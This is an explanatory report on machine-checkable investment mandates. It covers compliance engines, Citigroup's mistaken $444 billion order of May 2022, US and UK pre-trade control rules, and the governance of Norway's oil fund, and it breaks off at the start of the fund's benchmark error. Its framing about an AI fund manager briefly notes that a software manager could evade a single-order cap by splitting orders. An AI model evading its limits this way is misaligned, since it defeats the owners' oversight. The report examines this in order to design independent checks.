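# Machine-Checkable Investment Mandates and Independent Measurement of Compliance

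## What an investment mandate is and what it takes to check one

An investment mandate is the binding document that sets what a fund manager may do with someone else's money. It specifies an objective, the permitted assets, a benchmark and limits. The benchmark is a reference portfolio, usually built from published market indices, against which the money's owner compares the fund's holdings, return and risk. A limit can be a simple cap on the share of the fund in equities, or it can restrict a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as next year's volatility as forecast by a statistical model.

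A short computer program can check a simple cap on holdings by adding them up and comparing the total with the cap. Checking a limit that depends on a model requires access to that model, which often belongs to the manager. A legislature that let an AI system run a public fund would rely heavily on the written limits and on whoever measures compliance with them.

### From a legislature to a trading desk

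Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, is managed through a chain of delegation. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework* (2021), parliament (the Storting) makes the ministry responsible for the fund by statute, and the ministry issues a mandate to Norges Bank, the central bank. The bank's executive board is responsible for managing the fund, and an arm of the bank, Norges Bank Investment Management, does the investing. According to the ministry's *Governance model* (2025), decisions that are material to the fund's risk must go to the Storting before they take effect.

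The rules become more detailed at each lower level. The ministry's current mandate, *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (Finansdepartementet, 2025), requires the fund to hold between 60 and 80 percent in equities and between 20 and 40 percent in bonds. The ministry also requires the board to add its own limits and show them to the ministry at least three weeks before adopting them.

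The board does so in a second document, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, which is addressed to the chief executive of the investment arm. The board requires in it, for instance, that at least 60 percent of the equity portfolio overlap with its benchmark. If the two documents conflict, the ministry's prevails. Below the chief executive, every portfolio that an employee or an outside firm runs must also have a written mandate, with its own list of permitted investments and risk limits.

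Folketrygdfondet, which runs the smaller domestic sister fund, visually distinguishes the layers of rules in its *Investeringsmandat Statens pensjonsfond Norge (SPN)* (2025). It prints the ministry's wording in italics on a grey background and puts the board's additional rules between those paragraphs in ordinary type.

Other states divide the work differently. In the Australian Government's *Future Fund Investment Mandate Direction 2024* (2024), ministers tell the board of the country's sovereign fund to seek an average return of at least 4 to 5 percent a year above inflation over the long term, and leave the board to determine an "acceptable, but not excessive" level of risk. The direction is a legislative instrument. According to the Australian Government's explanatory statement (2024), the government had to consult the board before settling the direction, and any submission from the board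 goes before both houses of parliament. Japan's health minister sets goals for the public pension reserve under a statute on administrative agencies, most recently in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Government Pension Investment Fund Medium-Term Objectives* (2025). The Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) then chooses its mix of asset classes and selects, manages and evaluates outside managers, according to its *Operation Policy* (2024).

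Sovereign funds have a voluntary code, the 24 Santiago Principles of 2008, which the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) reprints in *Implementing the Santiago Principles* (2016). Under the code, the owner should set the objectives, the managers should carry out the strategy independently, and someone should measure the assets and performance and report them to the owner "according to clearly defined principles or standards". The code calls for a yearly audit but does not specify who should do the measuring.

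### The four parts of a check

Suppose an auditor wants to check whether Norway's fund keeps emerging-market debt within the ministry's limit of 5 percent of the bond portfolio. She needs the rule, the fund's positions and their prices. She also needs a classification of countries, because she can't tell from a bond's price whether its issuer comes from an emerging market. To check a limit on volatility, she would need a risk model as well.

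Any compliance check breaks down into these parts: the rule, the position and price data, the classifications and, for some limits, the risk model. Each has an author, an operator and someone with the power to change it, and they need not be the same people. For the Norwegian fund the ministry's mandate distributes the roles roughly like this:

| Part | Who writes it | Who runs it | Who can change it |
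|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The ministry; the board for supplementary limits | Norges Bank | The ministry or the board, each for its own limits |
| Positions and prices | Norges Bank, which sets the pricing principles | Norges Bank, with outside valuers for unlisted assets | Norges Bank |
| Classifications of markets and industries | Index firms | Index firms | Index firms |
| Risk model for volatility against the benchmark | Norges Bank | Norges Bank | Norges Bank, with the ministry's approval |

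How much of a rule a program can check depends on the rule's wording. The ministry lets the bank borrow for efficient management but not to increase the fund's exposure to risky assets, and a list of positions shows debts but not the reasons for them. Some of the numerical limits are also less strict than they look. The official English version of the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Management mandate for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017), since superseded, requires the bank to "organise the management with the aim that" forecast volatility stays below its ceiling. The current Norwegian text keeps that construction. Software can report the figure and the ceiling, but a lawyer would have to judge whether briefly exceeding the ceiling violates a duty to aim to stay below it.

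A mandate's limits can also change between versions. The version of the board's mandate that Norges Bank Investment Management publishes caps gross exposure through contracts for difference (derivatives that pay the change in an asset's price) at 5 percent of the fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management* lists a cap of 7 percent and an actual exposure of 5.1 percent in its table of limits for 31 December 2025. The 5 percent text appears to be the older one, and a checker who used it would wrongly report a breach.

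Some of the values needed to check a mandate are estimates. A listed share has a market price every day, but an office building does not, so the ministry requires an independent outside valuation of the unlisted property and infrastructure at least once a year. A check of the fund's 7 percent cap on unlisted property is only as accurate as those valuations. The ministry counts derivatives at their underlying economic exposure, so a manager cannot hold equity futures without having them count as equities. For an option, that exposure has to be calculated with a pricing model.

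Outsiders influence the mandate most through classifications. The fund may not own shares in companies that carry the industry code for crude oil producers in ICB, a commercial classification scheme. If a company already in the portfolio moves into that code, its shares remain permissible for only twelve months. Which equity markets count as emerging depends on FTSE's index, and for bonds it depends on Bloomberg's country list. An index firm can therefore change what the fund may hold without anyone in Oslo amending the mandate.

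Every debt instrument must have a credit rating, and Finansdepartementet requires the bank to document all its internal ratings. This implies that the manager can supply some of the ratings on which the limit for high-risk debt depends.

The bank picks the risk model's method of calculating volatility against the benchmark, and the ministry must approve it. This gives the owner a veto over the method but not a second calculation. The board also sets a limit on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, and the method for calculating that needs only the board's approval.

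### Holdings-based rules and model-based limits

A holdings-based rule is a limit that anyone can check using only positions, prices and reference data. On the last day of 2025, equities made up 71.2 percent of the Norwegian fund, within the permitted range of 60 to 80 percent. Its largest stake in a listed company outside real estate was 9.7 percent of the voting shares, below the maximum of 10 percent. These figures come from Norges Bank Investment Management, but anyone using the same inputs and conventions would get the same results.

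A model-based limit restricts an estimated quantity, whose value depends on a statistical model. The main one in fund management is expected relative volatility, also called expected tracking error: the forecast standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's. Norway's limit is 1.25 percentage points, which Norges Bank Investment Management translates as a gap of more than 1.25 points in only one year out of three. (The translation holds if the differences follow a bell curve.)

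The formula is

$$\text{expected relative volatility} = \sqrt{(w-b)'\,\Sigma\,(w-b)}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the fund's and the benchmark's weights in each asset, and the prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a square table with each asset's variance on the diagonal. Every other entry is the covariance of two assets, which is their correlation times their two volatilities. Unlike the weights, which are facts about the portfolio and the benchmark, $\Sigma$ is an estimate that Norges Bank Investment Management bases on historical price movements.

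Take a benchmark with half its value in asset A and half in asset B. The fund holds 60 percent A and 40 percent B, so it is 10 points overweight in one and 10 points underweight in the other. Each asset has a volatility of 20 percent a year. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation between them, the expression under the square root is

$$0.1^2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 \times 0.2^2 - 2\rho \times 0.1^2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0008\,(1-\rho)$$

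Expected relative volatility is about 0.89 percent if the assumed correlation is 0.9, and about 1.55 percent if it is 0.7. Against a limit of 1.25 percent, the same holdings pass under the first assumption and fail under the second, with the crossover at a correlation of about 0.80. Two analysts could reach these opposite results without any arithmetic error if one estimated the correlation from five calm years and the other from fifteen years that included a crisis. A 65 percent cap on asset A, by contrast, can be checked without estimating correlation. The fund holds 60 percent of its assets in A, so it would pass.

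The result can also change without a trade. If the correlation stays at 0.9 but both volatilities rise from 20 to 28 percent, the fund crosses the limit with the same portfolio. The Norwegian board planned for a similar case with its expected-shortfall limit. When extreme market volatility threatens a breach, the chief executive must recommend measures and the board decides on them.

A mandate written only in holdings-based rules would not account for how assets move together. The 10-point bet has an expected relative volatility of 0.28 percent if A and B have a correlation of 0.99, and 2.83 percent if they are uncorrelated. A cap on A treats these two funds as identical, though one takes ten times the risk of the other against its benchmark. An owner who cares about risk therefore has reason to want the volatility estimate, even though it is imprecise. The Norwegian ministry uses both kinds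 of rule. It keeps the volatility limit and requires the board to add others, such as a minimum overlap with the benchmark, for risks that expected relative volatility has captured poorly in the past.

Value at risk, or VaR, is the other common model-based measure. It is the loss that, on a model's estimate, the portfolio will exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. In symbols, for a loss $L$ and a confidence level $\alpha$ such as 95 percent,

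$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \text{the smallest } \ell \text{ for which } P(L > \ell) \le 1-\alpha$$

If returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero, VaR at 95 percent is 1.645 times the portfolio's own volatility, $\sqrt{w'\Sigma w}$, and doesn't depend on the benchmark. For the fund with 60 percent in A and 40 in B, one-year VaR is about 32.1 percent of its value at a correlation of 0.9 and about 30.4 percent at 0.7. The lower correlation pushed the fund over its limit on relative volatility but makes it look slightly safer by VaR, so a manager could not make both figures look better by changing the correlation alone.

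US regulation contains a model-based limit of this type. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 18f-4, which uses VaR to limit fund leverage, in *Use of Derivatives by Registered Investment Companies and Business Development Companies* (2020). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts New Regulatory Framework for Use of Derivatives by Registered Funds*, a fund's VaR may not exceed 200 percent of the VaR of a reference portfolio or, for funds on the absolute version of the test, 20 percent of net assets. The fund must run the test daily. If it is still over the limit after five business days, its derivatives risk manager must tell the board and the fund must report to the SEC, according to U.S. Bank's *Derivative risk management program and value-at-risk*.

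The relative version of the test is more robust than an absolute figure because a model that overstates all volatilities by the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged. The drawback is that the test barely detects the bet on A against B. For the two-asset fund, with the benchmark as the reference portfolio, the ratio is almost exactly 100 percent at either correlation. Morrison Foerster says the test helps the risk manager see whether derivatives are leveraging the fund, which is a different question from how far the fund has strayed from its benchmark.

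Some clauses fall outside both categories. No program can decide whether the Future Fund's risk is "acceptable, but not excessive" until the board defines that phrase with a number and a method, and the board's definition then becomes the effective rule.

### How independent the measurement is

Independent measurement means that a party the manager does not control calculates the compliance figure, using its own data, its own model or both. Owners often accept less independence than this, and the errors that can be detected depend on the arrangement.

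The mildest form of independence is separate staff inside the same firm, as under Rule 18f-4. The accounting firm Cohen & Co's *SEC Continues Modernization Efforts, Adopts Rule 18f-4 Use of Derivatives* explains that the derivatives risk manager must be an officer of the fund's adviser but not the fund's portfolio manager, and must report to the fund's board at least once a year. The risk manager can stop traders from checking their own work, but is still paid by the firm whose fund she measures and probably uses its systems.

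A separate firm that works from the manager's data is one step further removed from the manager. The Norwegian ministry's 2017 mandate provided for this by requiring the bank to supply information to companies or persons helping the ministry evaluate its management, and to keep the data behind its public reports ready for delivery in machine-readable form. The bank's contracts with data suppliers had to secure the same access. Such a firm can redo the calculations and try a different covariance matrix, but if a position is missing from the file or a price is wrong, its results will contain the same error.

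Full separation requires a firm with its own data and its own model. It would get positions from the custodian (the institution that holds the securities), buy prices elsewhere and estimate $\Sigma$ itself. Even then, the manager and the checker may share a supplier. If both load the same index firm's file, a mistake in the file affects both results, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

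If the manager and the checker use separate models, their forecasts will disagree. When the manager computes 0.89 percent and the checker 1.55, there is no true forecast to compare them against. Backtests, which compare a model's past forecasts with the gains and losses that followed, can discredit a bad model, but they take time and may not separate two reasonable ones. The mandate therefore has to specify in advance whose figure is binding. The checker's figure is only advice if the manager's is binding, but if the checker's is binding, the manager can only approximate the figure it will be held to when it trades.

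Holdings-based rules mostly avoid this dispute, so they are the natural place to start when writing a mandate as a formal specification, one exact enough for a program to decide whether a portfolio satisfies it. It is harder to determine how much of what a legislature cares about can be specified this way, and whether someone outside the manager's control can measure the rest well enough to hold an AI manager to it.

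## Pre-trade compliance engines and Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022

Investment firms already check holdings-based rules with software. A compliance engine, usually part of the system in which a manager enters orders, stores each client's restrictions as coded rules and tests proposed orders against them. A pre-trade check tests an order before it goes out, and a post-trade check tests the fund's actual holdings afterwards, usually once a day. According to Charles River's product page *Stay compliant at scale*, about 300 investment managers in 30 countries use the company's engine, which comes with more than 2,000 sample rules.

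Turning the mandate's sentences into such rules is known in the industry as guideline coding. Rao (2024), in *Guideline coding*, explains that the coder starts from a template. A "do not invest" clause uses a prohibition template, and a cap uses an exposure template, which measures a holding against the fund's net asset value (its assets minus its debts). The coder then tests the new rule by placing test trades and running it on model portfolios. Rao works for Acuity Knowledge Partners, which does this coding for investment managers.

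### Coding a 5 percent limit

Take the clause "no more than 5 percent of the fund in any one issuer". As a test on a proposed order, it becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{k \in G}(h_k+u_k+q_k)\,p_k}{N}\le 0.05$$

Here $G$ is the set of instruments that count towards the issuer. For each instrument $k$, $h_k$ is the number of units the fund holds, $u_k$ the number in earlier orders that have not yet traded, $q_k$ the number in the new order and $p_k$ the value of one unit. $N$ is the size of the fund. The coder has to decide how to define all of these, because only the 0.05 is given in the clause.

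Suppose a fund with net assets of €1,000 million holds €38 million of shares in a listed company and wants to buy €3 million more. It also owns €8 million of bonds from the company's finance subsidiary and has an earlier order for €2 million of shares that has not yet traded. An index fund in the portfolio holds the same company, and the fund's portion of that holding is worth €3 million. The fund also has options that give it the same exposure to the company as €5 million of shares.

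| What the coder counts | Running total (€ million) | Share of net assets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's shares, with the new order | 41 | 4.1% | Pass |
| Also the subsidiary's bonds | 49 | 4.9% | Pass |
| Also the unfilled order | 51 | 5.1% | Fail |
| Also the shares inside the index fund | 54 | 5.4% | Fail |
| Also the options, at their underlying exposure | 59 | 5.9% | Fail |

Each line is a defensible reading of the clause. The subsidiary is a separate legal entity, but its bonds would probably lose value if the parent failed, so an owner worried about a single bankruptcy would want to count them. To do that, the engine needs a file that assigns legal entities to corporate groups. To look through the index fund, it needs a current list of the fund's holdings.

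The choice of denominator or price can also reverse the result. If the fund has borrowed €40 million, its total assets are €1,040 million, and the €51 million that failed against net assets is only 4.9 percent of total assets. If the company's shares have risen 4 percent since last night's close, the €49 million on the second line is now about €50.5 million, and an order that passes at closing prices fails at live ones.

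Unfilled sales are harder to handle than unfilled purchases, because if the engine subtracts them, a manager can buy against a sale that never happens. Citigroup's London broker-dealer lost money this way in May 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. A trading desk meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it and resubmitted part of it, so Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no matching sale and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A check that netted the two orders would have shown no exposure.

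The coder must also decide what the engine does when data is missing. Rao describes an American portfolio that could hold at most 5 percent in bonds rated BBB, measured at the time of purchase. In 2024 the manager bought a newly issued bond that had no rating yet but was expected to receive a BBB. The coded rule ignored unrated securities, so the pre-trade check did not flag the purchase. Once the bond got its rating, the post-trade check showed that the portfolio was over the limit. The manager sold another BBB holding and reimbursed the client for the loss and the trading costs, and the coders changed the rule to include unrated bonds.

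Errors in coding can also produce too many warnings. Deloitte's *Less noise, please, and more signal* describes a global investment manager with about 550 accounts and products in North America and Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and more than 15 sets of regulatory rules. Staff in different parts of the firm had entered duplicate and possibly inaccurate rules, and the systems raised false alarms in several regions. Deloitte, describing its own work, reports that it and the manager recoded the rules from the contracts and regulations, which halved the number of rules for the accounts they covered. If half of those rules were dispensable, the firm can't have had a clear record of which clause each one came from. A formal language for rules would make the choices involved in coding each clause visible, but people would still have to make those choices.

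### From order to log

Suppose the coder has chosen to count the whole corporate group and any unfilled purchases. The portfolio manager enters the order for €3 million of shares. The engine builds a simulated portfolio, with the new shares added and the cash reduced, and runs every rule that applies to the fund. The issuer's share is 5.1 percent.

When an order breaks a rule, the engine's response depends on how the firm has classified that rule. A hard block stops the order, while a soft block produces a warning that an authorised person can override to let the order through. In both cases the engine should log which rule the order broke, by how much, and who overrode the warning, if anyone did. IHS Markit advertises an audit trail of all actions for its thinkFolio platform, along with four-eyes checks, in which a second person must approve what the first has done. The manager's staff can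 edit the platform's standard templates for European retail funds and American mutual funds.

A simple hard block can do harm when a fund is already over a limit. If the limit is 5 percent and a rising share price has taken the fund's holding in an issuer to 5.6 percent, the manager may want to sell down to 5.2 percent. A rule that rejects any order that would leave the holding above 5 percent would block that sale, although it reduces the breach. The coder has to write a rule that compares the portfolio before and after the order and blocks only orders that create or worsen a breach.

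One check before the trade isn't enough for large orders. Tom Driscoll of Charles River told Markets Media (*Got Compliance?*, 2014) that the first check usually happens before the order reaches the trading desk, possibly before anyone has decided where to trade it. He added that some compliance problems with large blocks appear only during execution. Charles River's product therefore repeats the tests when the trader places the order with a broker, during trading and afterwards. It can also test hypothetical trades.

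Compliance engines work best on bans, caps and rating or country limits, which they check by looking up attributes and adding up values. Driscoll said that some pre-trade guidelines "may involve risk measures as well", but did not say how many. In the same article, Joe Rodela, then head of US trading at Allianz Global Investors, doubted that pre-trade analytics and compliance controls fit together easily. He argued that the analytics estimate expected results from historical data, while the controls are meant to prevent the consequences of unforeseen activity.

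A computer can calculate the expected relative volatility of a simulated portfolio almost as easily as it can add up an issuer's shares. But if the manager's own analysts supply the covariance matrix and their estimates understate volatility, a hard block can let through trades that exceed the limit.

### The order of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to hedge part of a client's trade. The order system, PTE, accepted either the basket's dollar value or a number of units of a share index. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

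A data failure hid the mistake. The trader checked a single field, which normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down that morning and the system used minus 1 as the price, so the field showed minus 58 million, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

PTE then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader clicked a button labelled "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list. The most relevant soft block, a $100 million threshold for the whole basket, was at the bottom. Because the price feed was down, it showed only a message that the system could not find the basket's value.

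The hard blocks still cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed more than half of the basket by value. The trader confirmed the remaining 291 orders by clicking "OK" in a second window, which correctly showed their total as about $196 billion.

The orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's automated trading system, which refused seven of them because of missing data and closed markets. It began to sell the others in small slices over the day, and its own controls suspended most of them as trading went on. The FCA's figures show how much each layer caught:

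| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. Slicing the orders probably limited the damage as much as any of the checks did, since $24.6 billion of orders could still be executed until the trader cancelled them.

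The staff responsible for watching for such errors did not catch this one. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 CitiSmart alerts about oversized orders and did not escalate them. While the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake from a risk report, which showed a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one.

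### Why the limits failed to bind

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. This control would have prevented the incident, but the bank had never installed it in London. London also had a hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume, which would have cancelled every order in the basket, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The $2 billion block applied to each order separately, so it let through baskets of any size as long as each component stayed below the threshold. A human or software fund manager could evade a cap on single orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

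The level of a threshold matters as much as its type. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020 because of pandemic volatility, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 15 percent, the control stopped eight orders worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5 percent four days after the incident and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

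The bank also gave London a hard block on baskets above $4 billion. That limit is about 69 times the size of the basket the trader intended to sell, so a smaller typing error, such as $3 billion in place of $58 million, would not trigger it. A firm has to set a hard block above the largest legitimate order it expects, so only soft blocks and human attention can stop a wide range of mistaken orders below that limit.

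Citigroup already had evidence that it could not rely on staff to pay attention to warnings. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that traders often saw the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. People who often see false warnings learn to click through them, so the false alarms that Deloitte described are a safety problem as well as a cost. Also in 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers of the share-trading business in the region did not monitor overrides of soft blocks.

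Some traders could also change the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the traders did not know they needed approval. In another incident, in May 2021, engineers had switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug switched off several others with it. The system sent about 600 orders a second in one stock, more than a million in all, before staff stopped it. The exchange was the first to notice. Citigroup's monitoring did not detect the problem because it relied on notifications from the control that the bug had disabled.

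The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered weaknesses in the bank's trading controls going back to April 2018.

Citigroup's limits were meant to catch mistaken orders on a bank's trading desk, while a mandate limits what a fund may hold, and the fund's manager may have a motive to exceed it. The mechanics are similar enough for the same lesson to apply. A written limit constrains a portfolio only if the software enforces it as a hard block that the person trading can neither dismiss nor alter. The limit must also apply to the relevant total and be strict enough to stop the trades it is meant to prevent. The FCA observed that a hard block on baskets also offers some protection against deliberate abuse, though it stressed that this trader had made an honest error.

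### Keeping the limit out of the trader's hands

Before 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, in some cases without any check by the broker. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which governs who may control pre-trade limits. The SEC warned, for example, that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

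The rule requires a broker to test orders automatically before they reach the exchange and to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC would not let customers run the controls because a customer who did so would be "policing itself". A broker may buy its software from a company independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust the limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

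The one exception is that a broker may, by written contract, delegate certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. The delegating broker remains responsible for the result and may never delegate the financial limits.

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) closes several loopholes, though it gives only the staff's views and does not have the force of a rule. A broker cannot let an order through and cancel it a moment later, because the order might trade before it is cancelled. The broker must apply a credit limit to a customer's total orders and reduce the remaining credit as each order is entered, so the customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large order. The staff also look beyond formal ownership when judging whether a software supplier is independent, and the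 supplier's own assurance is not enough. A broker may raise a limit after orders have hit it, but must record why. All of this applies both to orders that a person types and to orders that a computer generates.

Brokers have not always kept the control the rule gives them. FINRA's *Market Access*, a report by the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that relied on outside suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked. Some had let a trading venue set their limits for bond orders, and a few were unsure what those limits were.

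The American rule separates the broker from its customer, but Citigroup's trader worked for the broker, a situation that the UK's rules on algorithmic trading address more directly. *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows a firm to submit an order its controls have blocked only exceptionally and for a specific trade, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. A soft block that a trader can dismiss alone requires neither step. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* adds a check outside the firm by requiring trading venues to reject orders that breach their limits, and a member that wants an exception must request one.

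After the May 2022 crash, ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, organised a review of pre-trade controls across the bloc, including how firms use hard and soft blocks. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most investment firms had such controls, but that their practices often diverged and were not always robust. ESMA (2026) then issued a briefing for national supervisors, which also touches on the use of AI in trading. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is not binding, but firms should treat it as a statement of what supervisors expect.

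An owner could apply the principle of Rule 15c3-5 to a mandate by having someone other than the fund's manager control the limits. A broker is poorly suited to most of this work because it sets limits to protect itself from a customer's losses and sees only the orders sent to it. If a fund puts 3 percent of its assets into a company through one broker and another 3 percent through a second, neither broker can tell that the fund has broken a 5 percent cap. Someone who sees all the fund's holdings, such as its custodian, has to run that check.

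## Norway's oil fund and the benchmark error reported in 2023

Norges Bank sees every position in Norway's oil fund, so it can run checks that no single broker could. It also calculates the benchmark the Ministry of Finance uses to judge the fund. In December 2021 the bank's investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), got part of that calculation wrong and did not notice for 14 months.

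### Who decides and who computes

Authority over the fund passes from the Storting through the ministry to Norges Bank's executive board. The central bank's governor chairs the board, which appoints NBIM's chief executive. The Storting also appoints a Supervisory Council to check that the bank follows its rules. According to its *Report for 2023* (2024), the Council may demand any information about the bank's affairs, adopts the bank's annual accounts, and must report to the Storting at least once a year.

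The Council may not review how the board uses its discretion, so it can't overrule an investment decision. It works mainly from the board's minutes, reports and memos, and sometimes hires outside firms to investigate a topic. Inside the bank, risk and compliance staff monitor the investment teams. An Internal Audit unit reviews the work of both groups and reports to the board. The accounting firm EY audits the accounts.

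The mandate leaves nearly all the calculation to the bank. Even for expected relative volatility, the bank chooses and runs the method, and the Ministry of Finance only approves it. But if the bank changes how it calculates reported risk or returns, it must explain why and also publish figures under the old method for the next two years. It must also estimate market risk in several ways.

Outside firms supply only inputs, such as the Bloomberg and FTSE indices and the valuations of unlisted assets. The bank must calculate returns under the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), an industry method, but the mandate does not require an outside firm to verify the returns. It also does not require anyone outside the bank to recalculate the benchmark or expected relative volatility.

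The bank also advises the ministry on the benchmark's design. The ministry twice sent its proposals to the bank for comment before adopting the current bond benchmark in November 2019, according to Finansdepartementet's *Mandatet for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2019). In 2026 the ministry asked the bank to assess the bond benchmark again, including whether weighting countries by gross domestic product (GDP) still spreads risk well enough, according to NBIM's *The Government Pension Fund Global*. An expert group appointed by the ministry has a similar but broader task. NBIM has since proposed cutting the share of government bonds in the bond benchmark from 70 to 50 percent, according to Wai's *Norges Bank slashes exposure to US government bonds* (2026).

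To address the conflict of interest, the mandate requires the staff who prepare such advice to be independent of anyone whose results it could affect. In 2023 the Supervisory Council questioned whether the bank had met a similar standard, because the board's minutes described advice on unlisted shares as "NBIM's draft letter". The board replied that a separate NBIM department writes the advice and that none of its staff receive performance pay.

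### The mandate sorted by how it can be checked

The table sorts the main investment clauses of the mandate, as amended in November 2025, by what a checker would need. "§ 2-4(6)" means the sixth paragraph of section 2-4.

| Clause | Requirement | Type | Needed besides positions and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 2-1(2)a | No securities from companies with head offices in Norway, and none in kroner | Holdings-based | Register of head offices |
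| § 2-1(2)b | No companies excluded under the ethical guidelines that applied until 6 November 2025 | Holdings-based | List of exclusions |
| § 2-1(2)d | No unlisted companies in countries that share no tax information with Norway | Holdings-based | List of treaties |
| § 2-1(2)f–g | No shares in oil producers or offshore drillers | Holdings-based | Industry codes |
| § 2-1(2)h | No Russian securities, except shares held on 28 February 2022 and not yet sold | Holdings-based | Holdings on that date |
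| § 2-4(1)–(4) | Ranges for equities and bonds, caps on unlisted property and infrastructure | Holdings-based | Valuations, exposure of derivatives |
| § 2-4(9), (11) | At most 5 percent of bonds in high-risk debt (as an aim) and 5 percent in emerging markets | Holdings-based | Credit ratings, country list |
| § 2-4(12) | At most 10 percent of a company's voting shares, with exceptions for property and renewable energy | Holdings-based | Number of voting shares |
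| § 2-4(15) | No short sales without an arrangement to borrow the securities | Holdings-based | Lending agreements |
| § 2-4(6) | Aim to keep expected relative volatility at or below 1.25 points | Model-based | Benchmark, risk model |
| § 2-5(1)h | A board limit on large expected shortfalls against the benchmark | Model-based | Benchmark, risk model |
| § 2-1(1)e | Derivatives only where they belong naturally with the investments | Judgement | Reason for each use |
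| § 2-4(7) | Spread expected excess return over several systematic risk factors | Judgement | Definition of a factor and of enough spread |
| § 2-4(8) | Give weight to governments' fiscal strength in risk management | Judgement | Evidence of how the bank did so |
| § 2-4(13)–(14) | No borrowing or reinvestment of collateral in order to raise exposure to risky assets | Judgement | Purpose of the transaction |

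Most of the mandate's numerical limits are holdings-based. The mandate also contains procedural duties with deadlines that anyone could check, such as publishing the annual report within three months of the year's end. The overall objective, the highest possible return after costs, can't be checked from the portfolio.

The ministry deliberately left at least one of the judgement clauses vague. Since 2012 it has told the bank to consider how well governments can service their debts. After trying to apply the clause, the bank advised dropping it in December 2021, but the ministry reworded it instead. Finansdepartementet's *Mandatet for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland forslag til endringer* (2024) explains that assessing fiscal strength requires closeness to the market, and that the ministry considered such assessments unsuitable for building into the benchmark. The new wording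 makes clear that the portfolio need not always deviate from the benchmark. A checker could look for evidence that the bank had considered fiscal strength, but not for a particular set of holdings.

The two model-based limits and the board's minimum overlap with the benchmark all depend on the benchmark clauses, which are not limits themselves. These clauses are also the closest the mandate comes to a formal specification. For equities, the ministry multiplies each country's market value by 2.5 in developed Europe, 1 in the United States and Canada, and 1.5 elsewhere, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. An outsider would still need information from the bank, because the equity benchmark is adjusted for the bank's tax position. NBIM made its error in the bond benchmark, which has a more complicated formula that includes several dates.

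### The formula and the wrong date

Government bonds make up 70 percent of the bond benchmark and corporate bonds 30 percent. The ministry weights the government bonds by each country's GDP to limit the fund's exposure to states with high and rising debt, since weighting by market value would give the most indebted countries the largest weights. It also caps each country's adjustment at twice its market weight, one of several technical changes meant to lower trading costs and make the benchmark easier to follow, according to Finansdepartementet's *Mandatet for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2020).

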